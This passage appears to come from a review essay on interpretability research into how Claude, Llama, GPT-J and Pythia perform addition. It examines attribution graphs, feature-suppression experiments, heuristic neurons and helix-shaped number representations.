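- The _6 + _9 feature is active only when there is a carry, because 6+9=15.

The _6 + _9 feature is therefore the closest thing to a carry in the diagram. It covers only two of the 45 pairs of digits that need one, 6+9 and 9+6, but the features for the other pairs could cover the rest. If _6 + _9 worked as a carry, though, it should raise the estimate of the sum or the tens digit of the answer. The papers instead describe it as feeding features for the last digit of the sum, and suppressing the last-digit features leaves sum ~92 mostly unchanged.

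Any later feature that relies only on sum = _5 cannot determine whether there was a carry. Of the five pairs of digits that activate sum = _5, 6+9 and 7+8 produce a carry, while 0+5, 1+4 and 2+3 do not.

Ameisen and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much features for the first digit of the sum matter. In one place they say that features for how a number starts have low influence on the output, but in another they include features for numbers starting with 9 or 95 among the important features in their graphs. A feature for "the sum starts with 9" would directly represent the tens digit of 95, after any carry. It would also be active on 30+65, which has no carry, so it isn't a carry feature either.

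Neither paper reports a carry feature for addition, and no box in the diagram represents one. This is only moderate evidence against a carry, because the simplified diagram leaves out many of the features in the full graph. One of the less influential miscellaneous features might respond to carries, though it would probably have little effect on the answer. A later section describes experiments in which other researchers looked for a carry in Llama, a model with public weights.

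### What one graph can establish

The graph for 36+59 shows each step the replacement model takes to reach 95 and what feeds into it. If experiments on the original model also support this account, that shows Claude uses these pathways on this sum. There may still be other pathways, because a graph is better at showing that something is present than that it is absent.

Claude might also have memorised the answer to 36+59. If so, the graph might contain a lookup-table feature for exactly those two numbers, but the diagram shows none. It has separate features for 36 and 59, but these only identify the numbers. A memorised answer is therefore less likely to play a large part, though the researchers could have dropped a weak contribution when they simplified the graph.

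Other parts of the computation may be hidden in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The score is 0.61 for one example graph from 18L, on a prompt unrelated to addition, so 39% of the influence in that graph starts at error nodes. The figure may be quite different for 36+59, where the prompt is short and the features are unusually clear, but even a tidy graph can omit much of the computation.

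The model could also represent a carry in a way the graph does not show. Suppose it had a "no carry" feature that lowered its estimate whenever the last digits added up to 9 or less. On 36+59 this feature would be inactive, so the estimate would stay higher, but the graph would not show why because it includes only active features.

It would help here to compare two graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues recommend for finding inactive features that matter and used to study how Claude recognises famous names. For addition, 31+54 and 36+59 would make a good pair because their tens digits match and both sums end in 5. If the graph for 31+54 differed only as expected, such as by having _1 + _4 instead of _6 + _9 and a lower size estimate, the case against a carry would be stronger. A feature that was active on only one of the sums and belonged to neither pathway would be worth investigating.

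The diagram also shows only what raises the score of one output, 95, but Claude's choice depends on the scores of other answers too. The most interesting alternative is 85, the answer a person gets by forgetting the carry. To explain why Claude does not answer 85, we would need to trace what raises and lowers the score of 85.

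## What Claude answers when one pathway is suppressed

The graph for 36+59 describes the replacement model, which may not compute 95 the same way Claude does. To check the graph against Claude itself, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of one supernode at a time while Claude processed the same prompt. They then measured how later supernodes responded and what answer Claude gave.

If the two pathways are separate, suppressing one should leave the other working. Claude should still give a number of roughly the right size without the last-digit pathway, and a number ending in 5 without the magnitude pathway.

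### How the researchers suppress a supernode

The researchers set each feature in the supernode to the negative of its original value, so an activity of 3 becomes −3. No ordinary prompt can put a feature in this state, because JumpReLU never outputs a negative value.

The researchers set features to negative values because switching them off often changes the output very little. They suspect this is because their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. In 36+59, for example, the feature for the exact number 36 might still pass later layers the information that the number ends in 6, even with the _6 feature switched off.

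The procedure, which they call constrained patching, takes two forward passes through Claude. In the first pass, they record the output of every MLP layer. For the second pass, they choose a layer *ℓ* and, up to that layer, replace the MLP outputs with adjusted recordings:

*y*′(*m*) = *y*(*m*) + (*M* − 1) × *a* × *d*(*m*)

Here *y*(*m*) is the recorded output at layer *m*, *a* is the feature's original activity, and *d*(*m*) is the list of numbers the feature writes to that layer. The steering factor *M* changes nothing at 1, removes the feature at 0 and reverses it at −1. After layer *ℓ*, Claude's MLP layers run as usual and respond to the change. The attention patterns keep their original values throughout.

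Using recordings avoids counting the same effect twice, because the MLP layers up to *ℓ* cannot respond to changes in earlier layers. Adding the feature's contribution at each layer while the model runs would be simpler, but it could cause this double counting. A change at layer 2 may alter what the MLP at layer 3 computes, and the method would then add the feature's contribution to layer 3 as well.

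It isn't entirely clear how strongly Ameisen and colleagues steered on the prompt 36+59. They describe a simple reversal in the text but label the results chart "−2×". A reversal subtracts twice the feature's original contribution, so the label may refer to that. However, their charts for two other prompts use "−1×", and for one of these they explicitly equate a factor of −1 with a reversal. By that convention, "−2×" would mean subtracting three times the original contribution, a change 1.5 times as strong as a reversal.

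### Which effects the method guarantees

For example, if the edge from _9 to add _9 were 1.5, reversing _9 would change it to −1.5 and lower the input to add _9 by 3. With attention frozen, this follows from the same weights that the researchers used to draw the edge in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe direct effects between features as "nearly forced" to agree with the graph. Agreement is certain if *ℓ* is the layer where the second feature takes its input. So a fall in add _9 after suppressing _9 is very weak evidence that the graph is accurate.

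The researchers regard the effects on the later steps, from add _9 through _6 + _9 and sum = _5 to the answer 95, as the real test of the graph. Claude's own MLP layers have to pass the change on for it to reach these steps, and they could instead compensate for it.

Changes in the answer are even stronger evidence, because the answer comes directly from Claude, while measuring a supernode depends on the transcoder and on how the researchers grouped its features. The exception is a feature that directly raises the score of 95, such as sum = _95. Reversing it lowers that score almost automatically, so only the answer Claude gives instead is informative.

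The choice of *ℓ* also matters, because if *ℓ* is too late, the features that should respond are inside the fixed range and can't change. The researchers saw this in 18L, which completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with DAG. They expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13, where the features for the acronym's letters begin, and to shrink for later choices of *ℓ*.

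Researchers typically try suppressing a pathway at several layers and use the layer with the largest effect. This makes each suppression look as powerful as possible, but it shouldn't make the other pathway look more independent than it is, because a powerful intervention is, if anything, more likely to disturb both pathways.

### The effects on the two pathways

Suppressing either _6 or _9 shut down the entire last-digit pathway. Activity fell in _6 + _9, in sum = _5, and in sum = _95, where the two pathways meet. The magnitude pathway, including sum ~92, stayed mostly intact. Claude's answer changed to 98 when the researchers suppressed _6, and to 91 when they suppressed _9.

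Suppressing the rough-size inputs, ~30 or ~59, weakened the low-precision lookup-table features and the sum ~92 feature but left the last-digit pathway unchanged.

If the researchers had suppressed only the last digits, the magnitude pathway might have kept working simply because it is harder to disrupt. But they also suppressed the magnitude pathway's inputs, and that pathway failed while the last-digit pathway kept working.

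The evidence from Claude's answers is less complete. Ameisen and colleagues chart the scores of possible answers after suppressing _6, _9, _6 + _9 and sum = _95, but the chart has no panel for ~30 or ~59. If the last digit survives without the magnitude pathway, Claude should give answers such as 85 or 105, which end in 5 but have the wrong size. Testing this would be valuable because the evidence that the last digit survives currently comes from the activity of features.

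The other two interventions in the chart made the answer less certain. Suppressing _6 + _9 spread the answer over a range of about 5. Suppressing sum = _95 spread it over a wider band, which the researchers think may come from the sum ~92 features.

The first of these results roughly shows how precise the size estimate is on its own. Any five consecutive numbers that include 95 are within 4 of it, and an estimate within 4 is enough to find the sum once the last digit is known. A spread of about 5 therefore fits the two-pathway account well. The spread doesn't reflect the size estimate alone, though, because reversing _6 + _9 also lowers the score of every answer ending in 5.

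The wider band is harder to interpret. The sum = _95 feature probably comes late in the computation, so Claude may have few layers left to compute another answer.

### Where the 8 and the 1 come from

If Claude added the remaining digit to itself, that would explain the answer 98 but not the answer 91. With the 6 suppressed, 9+9=18 ends in 8, which matches 98. With the 9 suppressed, 6+6=12 would give 92, not 91. Ameisen and colleagues point out this mismatch and warn against reading too much into such "numerology".

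A simple calculation supports their caution. If each intervention produced a random last digit other than 5, each would have a one in nine chance of matching the doubling rule, and the chance of at least one match in two attempts would be about 21%. Claude gave neither 99 nor 96, the answers we would expect if it treated the suppressed digit as 0.

Still, Claude gave 98 confidently. If suppressing _6 had only removed information about the last digit, Claude's predictions should have spread over several numbers, as they did when _6 + _9 was suppressed. Some other part of the model must have made 8 more likely as the last digit.

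Reversing _6 may have activated a lookup-table feature that is normally inactive on this prompt. The virtual weights show that add _9 feeds several such features, including _9 + _9. Suppose, with invented numbers, that _9 + _9 has a threshold of 1.5 and receives 1 from the 9 in 59 and −1 from the 6 in 36, for a total of 0. Removing _6 would raise the total to 1, still below the threshold, but reversing _6 would raise it to 2 and activate the feature.

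This shows how reversing a feature could create a new last digit, but not why _9 + _9 would determine that digit instead of _0 + _9 or _9 + _1, which also receive input from add _9. To find out, the researchers could trace a new graph for the answer 98 with _6 suppressed. Measuring only the supernodes from the original graph would miss any feature that the steering activated.

The acronym test also produced a confident replacement. 18L gave DAG a probability of 99% before Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Group" features, and gave ADA 85% afterward. Evidently, when part of a computation is suppressed, the model may fill in something else instead of leaving a gap. When Claude answered 98, it probably still worked out a last digit, but the wrong one.

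### Why 98 and not 88

The tens digit of 98 is a separate problem. If the magnitude pathway estimates the sum as 92 and the last digit is 8, the answer should be 88, which is 4 away from the estimate, rather than 98, which is 6 away.

Ameisen and colleagues say that the remaining magnitude signals preserve the tens digit of the original problem. But an estimate of 92 wouldn't preserve it, because combining 92 with a last digit of 8 gives 88, which changes the tens digit from 9 to 8. The magnitude signal must therefore contain more than a single estimate of 92. This is an inference from the published answers, and the researchers don't discuss it.

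One candidate is a feature for sums that begin with 9. The researchers show the output weights of one such feature, which raises the scores of all numbers from 0 to 999 that start with 9. Combined with a rough estimate that rules out 9 and the 900s, it would keep the answer in the nineties whatever the last digit. They don't report how active it was while _6 was suppressed, so its role in producing 98 is a guess.

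A simpler explanation is that the label "~92" is slightly off and the combined signal is centred elsewhere. A centre of 95, the true sum, would explain the answers well. The table compares the explanations, taking the last digit of each answer as given.

| Suppressed | Last digit | Nearest to 92 | Nearest to 95 | In the nineties | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
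| _6 | 8 | 88 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| _9 | 1 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |

The estimate must be above 93 to give 98 rather than 88, and below 96 to give 91 rather than 101. A single estimate of 94 or 95 would therefore account for all three answers without a feature that represents the first digit.

Several magnitude features acting together could produce such an estimate. The ~40 + ~50 feature makes answers around 90 more likely, which is closer to 88 than to 98, while the ~36 + ~60 feature makes answers around 96 more likely, which is closer to 98. The ~36 + ~60 feature may have more influence on the output.

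The steering may also have changed the size estimate. Claude's answer, 98, is correct for 39+59, so reversing _6 may have made its representation of 36 more like that of 39. This would both change the last digit and raise the estimate by 3. Such a small increase could easily go unnoticed in a pathway that remained "mostly" intact.

The sum 36+59 is a poor test for distinguishing these explanations because 95 is in the middle of the nineties. A better test would be 33+59=92. If suppressing the 3 again gave a last digit of 8, an accurate size estimate would produce 88, while a feature for sums beginning with 9 would produce 98. An answer of 88 would also count against the idea that steering turns the first number into 39.

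### How separate the pathways are

In these experiments, suppressing the feature for one digit changed the last digit of Claude's answer to 36+59 but left the answer in the nineties. This makes it unlikely that Claude simply retrieves 95 as a memorised answer, because the suppression might then have left 95 in place or produced an unrelated number.

The answers 98 and 91 are weaker evidence against the school method, because it could produce them too. If Claude added 9 to 9 by the school method, it would write down 8 and carry 1, and 3+5+1=9 would give 98. The school method also gives 91 for 36+55, where 6+5=11 produces a carry. The stronger evidence against carrying is that sum ~92 stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit pathway. If the size estimate depended on a carry from that pathway, it should have fallen too.

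The pathways are also not completely separate. Both start from the same two number tokens, and a feature such as 36 contains information about both the last digit and the size. The pathways join again at sum = _95. The results concern the steps between these points, where Claude can lose most of one pathway and keep most of the other.

Freezing attention may make the pathways look more separate in this part of the computation than they are. In an ordinary forward pass, a change to _6 could alter how much later positions attend to the token 36, which could also affect the size estimate. The experiment blocks this influence by design. Repeating it with attention free to change would show whether the magnitude pathway stays intact.

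Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse, because they steer whole supernodes and mainly check whether the effects go in the expected direction. For addition, they report these tests on a single sum. The operand plots and virtual weights give good reason to expect similar results on other sums, but confirming this would require more suppression tests, ideally including sums with no carry and sums close to a multiple of ten.

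## The same features in citations, tables and code

The plots and tests so far used prompts with a plus sign, but much of the addition a language model must do in ordinary text has no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues noticed, while inspecting text examples for the _6 + _9 feature, that it was also active in many passages with no written sum.

The passages come from four public datasets, two of them collections of conversations. For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues show the passages that activate it most strongly and others that activate it less. For the _6 + _9 feature, Lindsey and colleagues found that the next token could often be expected to end in 5 because a number ending in 6 was being added to one ending in 9. They don't say how often, and they chose their three published examples by inspection, not by sampling.

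### Three texts without a plus sign

The first example is a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements. Each row begins with the start and end times of a period. In the last row, the period starts at minute 6, and the feature is most active just before the minute of the end time, 45.

The table has no column for the length of a period, but subtracting the start from the end in the previous five rows gives 38.17, 38.30, 38.45, 38.59 and 38.74 minutes. The next length should be about 38.9 minutes, which rounds to 39, and 6+39=45. With decimals, the sum in the last row is 6.45+38.89=45.34.

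The second example is a table of a company's monthly revenue and costs. The costs for the third, fourth and fifth months are $17,940, $26,880 and $35,820, and the feature is active just before $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues say the cost rises by $8,970 from $26,880, but the actual step is $8,940, the same as the month before. The sum in thousands works with either figure, since 26 thousand plus about 9 thousand is 35 thousand, and the model has to write the 35 first.

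On this reading, Claude treats 26,880 as 26 but rounds 8,940 up to 9. A person adding column by column would get 6+8=14 in the thousands, then add a carry from the hundreds. Rounding 8,940 up to 9 gives the same last digit without the carry.

The third example is a reference to an article in the journal *Polymer*, in the form "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". Here 36 is the volume, 837 is the page and 1995 is the year. A journal that publishes one volume a year, starting with volume 1 in its first year, publishes volume *v* in the year

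first year + *v* − 1

A library catalogue dates the first volume of *Polymer* to March 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959+36=1995. That is the correct year for the cited article, *A novel method to fabricate bioabsorbable scaffolds* by Whang, Thomas and colleagues (1995), which begins on page 837 of that volume.

| Text | The 6 | The 9 | Result | How the text gives the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical table | start at minute 6 | length of about 39 minutes | minute 45 | only through earlier start and end times |
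| Cost column | 26 thousand | step of about 9 thousand | 35 thousand | only through earlier costs, after rounding |
| Journal citation | volume 36 | the year 1959 | the year 1995 | not at all; it depends on knowing the journal |

In all three texts, the reader has to supply the 9, which leaves some room for finding a 6 and a 9 after the fact. Two of the ten ordered pairs of last digits whose sum ends in 5 are 6+9 and 9+6, so a sum ending in 5 has about a one in five chance of fitting the label by accident. Three accidental matches in a row would be unlikely if the researchers had fixed the two numbers in advance, but they chose both the passages and the numbers after seeing where the feature was active.

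There are also other ways to reach the first two answers. The end times in the astronomical table grow by 27.2 and then 28.6 minutes, so adding about 30 to the last end time, at minute 15, gives 45. In the cost table, the first cost is 30% of revenue, and 30% of the fifth month's revenue of $119,600 is $35,880, which also begins with 35. The activity of _6 + _9 suggests that Claude does add a 6 and a 9 in these places, but Lindsey and colleagues present no graph or suppression test for either table. They present both for the citation, so it is by far the best evidence of the three.

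### The graph for the citation

In the diagram of this graph, the prompt is "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", and Claude completes the year with the single token 995. The graph contains five kinds of feature that also appear in the graphs of plain sums: add ~36, add _6, ~36 + ~60, _6 + _9 and sum = _95. They combine with two groups of journal features, one for journals founded around 1960 and the other for journals founded in years ending in 0. Near the output, other features promote 995 and any number in the 990s.

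One pathway combines the rough founding date and rough volume number through ~36 + ~60, and the other combines their last digits through _6 + _9. Claude doesn't need a separate feature for 1959. If "founded in a year ending in 0" has a positive weight to _6 + _9, that connection builds in the formula's subtraction of 1. A model that connected the founding-year feature to _6 + _0 instead would output 1996.

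The overlap with plain addition is a little less surprising than it first looks, because the citation involves the same sum, 36+59=95, once the 1900 is removed. A different volume of *Polymer*, or a journal from another decade, would better test how widely the features are shared. Volume 26, for instance, came out in 1985 (26+1959), so its graph should keep the _6 + _9 feature but have different features for rough size.

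### Changing 1995 to 1998

Lindsey and colleagues then steered the lookup-table features in Claude itself, using the method from the previous section. Without steering, Claude gave 995 a probability of 98.6%. In one test, they set _6 + _9 to minus twice its original value. In another, they set it to minus its original value and switched on _9 + _9 in its place.

| Answer | No steering | _6 + _9 suppressed | _9 + _9 in place of _6 + _9 |
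|---|---|---|---|
| 993 | 0.1% | 22.2% | 2.2% |
| 994 | 0.4% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 995 | 98.6% | not listed | 18.2% |
| 997 | 0.1% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| 998 | 0.1% | 8.5% | 66.6% |

The replacement changed the year from 1995 to 1998, which is the expected result if the feature supplies the last digit, because 9+9=18. This is a more demanding test than suppression, because almost any damage to the computation could stop Claude from answering 1995, but here the new last digit, out of nine possible, matched the one implied by the researchers' labels. The 18.2% that remained for 995 may be due to the weaker suppression in this test.

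The result may also help explain why Claude answered 98 in the plain sum after the researchers suppressed the _6 feature. The steering may have activated the _9 + _9 feature. The citation shows that this feature can produce a final 8, but not that it was active in the earlier experiment.

The tens digit is less informative here. All the listed answers are in the 990s, and the features that promote numbers in that range stayed fully active in both tests. Those features could have kept the answer in the 990s regardless of the size estimate.

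Lindsey and colleagues add that suppressing _6 + _9 had a weak direct effect on the answer and a strong indirect one. The direct effect is what the feature adds to the score of 995 through the residual stream, without acting through any later feature. The indirect effect goes through sum = _95 and then the feature that promotes 995. Both of those later features fell to zero when _6 + _9 was made negative, while ~36 + ~60 stayed at 100%.

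Rough arithmetic shows why the difference matters. A language model converts scores into probabilities so that each point of difference between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. Before the steering, 995 was roughly 1,000 times as likely as 997, a lead of about 7 points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that _6 + _9 directly adds half a point to 995. Setting it to minus twice its value would make it subtract one point instead, reducing the lead by 1.5 points to 5.5, and 995 would still be more than 200 times as likely as 997. If the later features were contributing another 8 points, losing them as well would put 997 ahead.

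As in the tests on 36+59, the indirect effect is the more useful evidence. Claude's later layers stopped producing 995, which is good evidence that Claude uses the lookup-table feature as a step towards the year, and that the feature isn't just active alongside some other mechanism.

### A sum inside a longer calculation

In the citation, the sum is the answer, but often it is only an intermediate step, and a feature that pushed the model to write it immediately would then lead to a wrong answer. To see how Claude handles this, Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==". In Python, an assert statement checks that something is true, so the correct continuation is 27.

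The graph contains a lookup-table feature for 4+5, which is also active on plain addition prompts, and another for 3×9. The 4+5 feature has two effects that work against each other:

- It directly raises the score of 9, which is the wrong answer here.
- It activates features that take 9 as an input, including the one for 3×9, and these raise the score of 27.

Two looser rules promote 27. One pathway represents multiplying by 3, and another promotes multiples of 9. The second doesn't distinguish 27 from 18 or 36, much as sum = _5 doesn't distinguish 95 from 85. Here too, Claude seems to combine partial rules with a memorised entry.

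According to the graph, the deciding factor is a group of features for the type of expression, which are active when a sum is about to be multiplied by something else. They help activate both lookup-table features and also activate a feature that appears to mean "9, as an intermediate step".

This last feature could be what stops Claude from writing 9, since 9 is among the tokens it suppresses most strongly. But Lindsey and colleagues caution that the effect is weak in the graph, and that the strongest influences against 9 come from error nodes, which can't be interpreted. So the graph explains the support for 27 fairly well but the suppression of 9 poorly.

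They say the graph suggests a general strategy, in which lookup-table features do the basic calculations and other features determine how the results are used. I would expect something similar in any model that can do both kinds of problem, but the evidence for this particular arrangement is a single graph, and they report no suppression test. An obvious next step would be to suppress the expression-type features, which should make the model more likely to answer 9. Another test would be to remove the brackets. In "assert 4 + 5 * 3 ==" the multiplication comes first and the answer is 19, so the 4+5 feature ought to have much less influence, even though the numbers and signs are the same.

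### Months and weekdays in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the reuse of addition more systematically in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study from outside Anthropic. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that Llama adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and later converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle of twelve months, though that method would also work.

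Their main evidence comes from copying activity between prompts. They found the small part of the residual stream that carries the result at the last token. Then they ran Llama on a sum such as 6+8 and copied this part into a run on an unrelated question about months. If both tasks use the same kind of number, Llama should now answer February. When they copied it around layer 18, Llama gave the predicted month about as often as it normally gets such questions right. The copied sum also produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.

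Copying in the other direction also worked. When activity from "six months after August" is copied into a plain addition prompt, Llama should answer 14. Over 60% of such transfers gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114. None of the transfers made Llama write a month.

Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", but in 63% of the transfers from questions it got wrong, the copied activity produced the correct sum (30 in this example). In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. The graph for (4 + 5) * 3 shows a similar separation between computing a sum and using it.

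Feucht and colleagues also traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. All but one of the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

This is stronger evidence of reuse than the three passages for Claude, because it covers every combination of starting point and step in the range tested. But it comes from a different model, Llama, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming other models work the same way. They do not establish how Llama converts the sum back into a month.

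### Choosing what to add

These findings don't explain how Claude recognises that it should add, or which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues say this recognition has to happen before the addition features can operate, and they leave explaining it to future research.

Choosing which numbers to add is harder in ordinary text than in "calc: 36+59=". In the citation, Claude has to use the volume, 36, and ignore the page, 837, although the page is closer to the year. Attention probably plays a large part in this, but the graph does not explain attention. The astronomical table is harder still, because Claude must somehow get 39 minutes from earlier rows before it can add the 6.

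The questions for Llama avoid this problem because "six months after August" gives both numbers and makes the operation clear. The expression-type features in the code example come closest to an explanation, because they show Claude using the form of a problem to activate the right lookup tables. But the code includes signs and brackets, while nothing in a citation marks the volume number as something to add.

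## Evidence from neurons and number representations in open models

The evidence on Claude comes from one company, one kind of transcoder and a model that outsiders can't inspect. Two groups have studied addition in models with public weights, and neither used transcoders. One looked at single neurons, and the other looked at how the models represent numbers in the residual stream.

### Finding the neurons that matter

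In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general method or from memory. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without further training on arithmetic. Their prompts were bare problems such as "226 - 68 =", covering all four operations and numbers from 0 to 300. They give most of their details for Llama3-8B.

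To find the parts of the model that matter, the researchers used activation patching, copying the output of one component at a time from one problem into another and measuring how far the answer shifted. Most MLP layers mattered, but very few attention heads did. Six heads were enough for addition. Three of them are also used for the other operations, and each of these three copies either the first number, the operator or the second number to the equals sign.

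The researchers also blocked earlier tokens from influencing the tokens that these three heads copy, and the model did just as well. So Llama3-8B doesn't seem to start adding at the position of the second number. The parallelogram argument for Claude works only if the same is true of Claude.

Next they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from the model's activity. The probes could predict the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. The researchers patched the neurons in those later layers one at a time and kept the 200 with the largest effect in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, which gave 3,200 neurons for each operation. The model could still do the arithmetic when they fixed all the other neurons in these layers at their average activity.

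### The kinds of heuristic

For each of these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activity for every pair of numbers and checked which answers its output favoured. They found these kinds of heuristic for addition:

- A range heuristic is active when an operand or the result lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180.
- A remainder heuristic is active when an operand or the result leaves a particular remainder, for example when it is even.
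- A pattern heuristic is active when certain digits match. One example is a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. "Ends in 5" also belongs here.
- An identical-operands heuristic is active when the two numbers are equal.

An automatic test then matched neurons to heuristics. If *k* problems meet a heuristic's condition, the test takes the *k* problems on which the neuron is most active and counts how many of them meet the condition. The neuron matches the heuristic if at least 60% do. For neurons that push directly towards an answer, the ranking also considers how much they favour the correct one. By this test, 91% of the selected neurons implement at least one heuristic.

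That figure overstates the evidence, because the 60% threshold is lenient for broad heuristics. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron with random activity would overlap with "the first number is even" by about 50%. For "ends in 5" the overlap by chance is only about 10%, so a match is much stronger evidence. The researchers also tested each neuron against many heuristics, which gave it many chances to match one.

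### Switching the heuristics off

Switching off neurons provides better evidence. In one experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time and tested the model on 100 problems that met that heuristic's condition and 100 that didn't. On the problems that met the condition, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it generally fell less on the others.

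Most answers therefore did not change when a whole heuristic was removed. Nikankin and colleagues say this is because some neurons stay inactive on problems where their heuristic should apply, and because several heuristics support each answer, so the others can make up for the missing one.

In the other experiment, the researchers took a single problem and switched off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to it, then compared this with switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. Switching off the relevant neurons reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined. The drop probably doesn't just reflect general damage to the model, since *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that in earlier work, removing arithmetic neurons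 left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

The researchers call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They claim that many independent rules each slightly raise the scores of some answers, and that the correct answer comes out on top because the rules together raise its score the most. The model has memorised these rules, but not every sum.

They also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. On this evidence, the model makes mistakes because its rules are too weak or unreliable, rather than too few.

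### What the Claude graphs add

Much of this matches the Claude findings. Ameisen and colleagues equate their add features with heuristics about an operand, and their sum features with heuristics about the result. Their graphs also show the order of the steps. Nikankin and colleagues distinguish neurons that respond to one operand, which often pass information on to later layers, from neurons that respond to both and favour particular answers. But they don't trace which neurons feed into which others.

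The graphs also show a lookup-table stage that is missing from the list of heuristics. Apart from "identical operands", every addition heuristic in the list concerns either one operand or the result, so none corresponds to _6 + _9. The matching test would probably miss such a neuron too, because the neuron would be active on only a fifth of the sums that end in 5, far below the 60% needed to count as an "ends in 5" neuron. Any such neurons may be among the 9% that matched no heuristic, whose patterns the researchers could not clearly identify.

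This stage may also be less necessary in Llama. The parallelogram constraint applies to neurons that add up their inputs and then apply a threshold, as those in GPT-J and Pythia do. Llama has gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two such totals and multiplies them. If one total is positive only when the sum is at least 5, and the other only when it is at most 5, their product is positive only when the sum is exactly 5, so one neuron can detect that sum in a single step.

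Llama does have something resembling lookup-table entries, though. In the study of months and weekdays, Feucht and colleagues found that about 17 of the 28 addition neurons use one total to read the starting point and the other to read the number of steps. For times of day, one neuron combines "the starting hour is a multiple of 5" with "the number of steps leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5". This is close to a lookup-table feature, but it uses remainders after division by 5 instead of last digits. The similarity is weaker on plain sums, where all 28 neurons read both numbers through both totals.

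### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the same 10,000 sums that Ameisen and colleagues used. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right, respectively. They did most of the detailed work on GPT-J because its simpler MLPs are easier to interpret.

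Researchers recorded GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer for each number from 0 to 360. A Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into repeating waves, showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The researchers added a period of 100 to this list, partly because that wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. For numbers below 100, the activity also changed almost linearly with the number.

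A point that goes round a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix, like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark use a generalised helix with four circles and one line:

*h*(*a*) = *C* × [ *a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]

Here *h*(*a*) is the model's activity for the number *a*, and *T* is the period of each circle. The brackets contain one value for the line and two for each circle. The matrix *C*, which the researchers fit to the data, converts these nine values into a position in the residual stream.

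### Adding by angles

One can add two numbers on a circle by adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add this way and call the method the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks.

On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. The two angles add up to 540 degrees. Subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 180 degrees, which stands for 5. The full turn represents the ten in the sum, 15, so this circle gives the last digit but doesn't show whether there was a carry.

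The table does the same for 36+59 on all four circles.

| Period | Degrees per unit | 36 | 59 | Total, without full turns | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 | odd |
| 5 | 72 | 72 | 288 | 0 | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 216 | 324 | 180 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 129.6 | 212.4 | 342 | 95 or 195 |

The circle with period 100 would almost be enough by itself if it were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 11 degrees can turn 95 into 92. The same error on the circle with period 10 would not change the nearest digit, because digits there are 36 degrees apart. So the circle with period 100 gives a rough size and the circles with shorter periods give the exact last digit, much like the two pathways in Claude.

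The straight line has the same weakness. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and tried to add using only positions on that line. The fit was nearly perfect (*R*² = 0.997), yet for sums below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

### How well the helix fits

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activity at that number with the helix's approximation of the activity for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer for the helix and for several alternatives.

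| Replacement | Rise in the score of the right answer |
|---|---|
| the model's actual activity for the right number | 8.34 |
| helix (four circles and a line) | 7.21 |
| four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| the nine main directions in which the activity varies | 6.13 |
| a polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activity. It also does better than the nine main directions, which are a strong baseline because they are taken from the data without assuming any shape. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no such effect, so having nine adjustable values doesn't by itself explain the result.

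Removing the line has little effect. The line matches rough size most directly, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's results suggest that much of the information about rough size also comes from the circle with period 100. The two are hard to separate because, in GPT-J, part of that circle closely resembles the line.

The same kind of patching showed where the sum appears. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the helices for both numbers to the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers.

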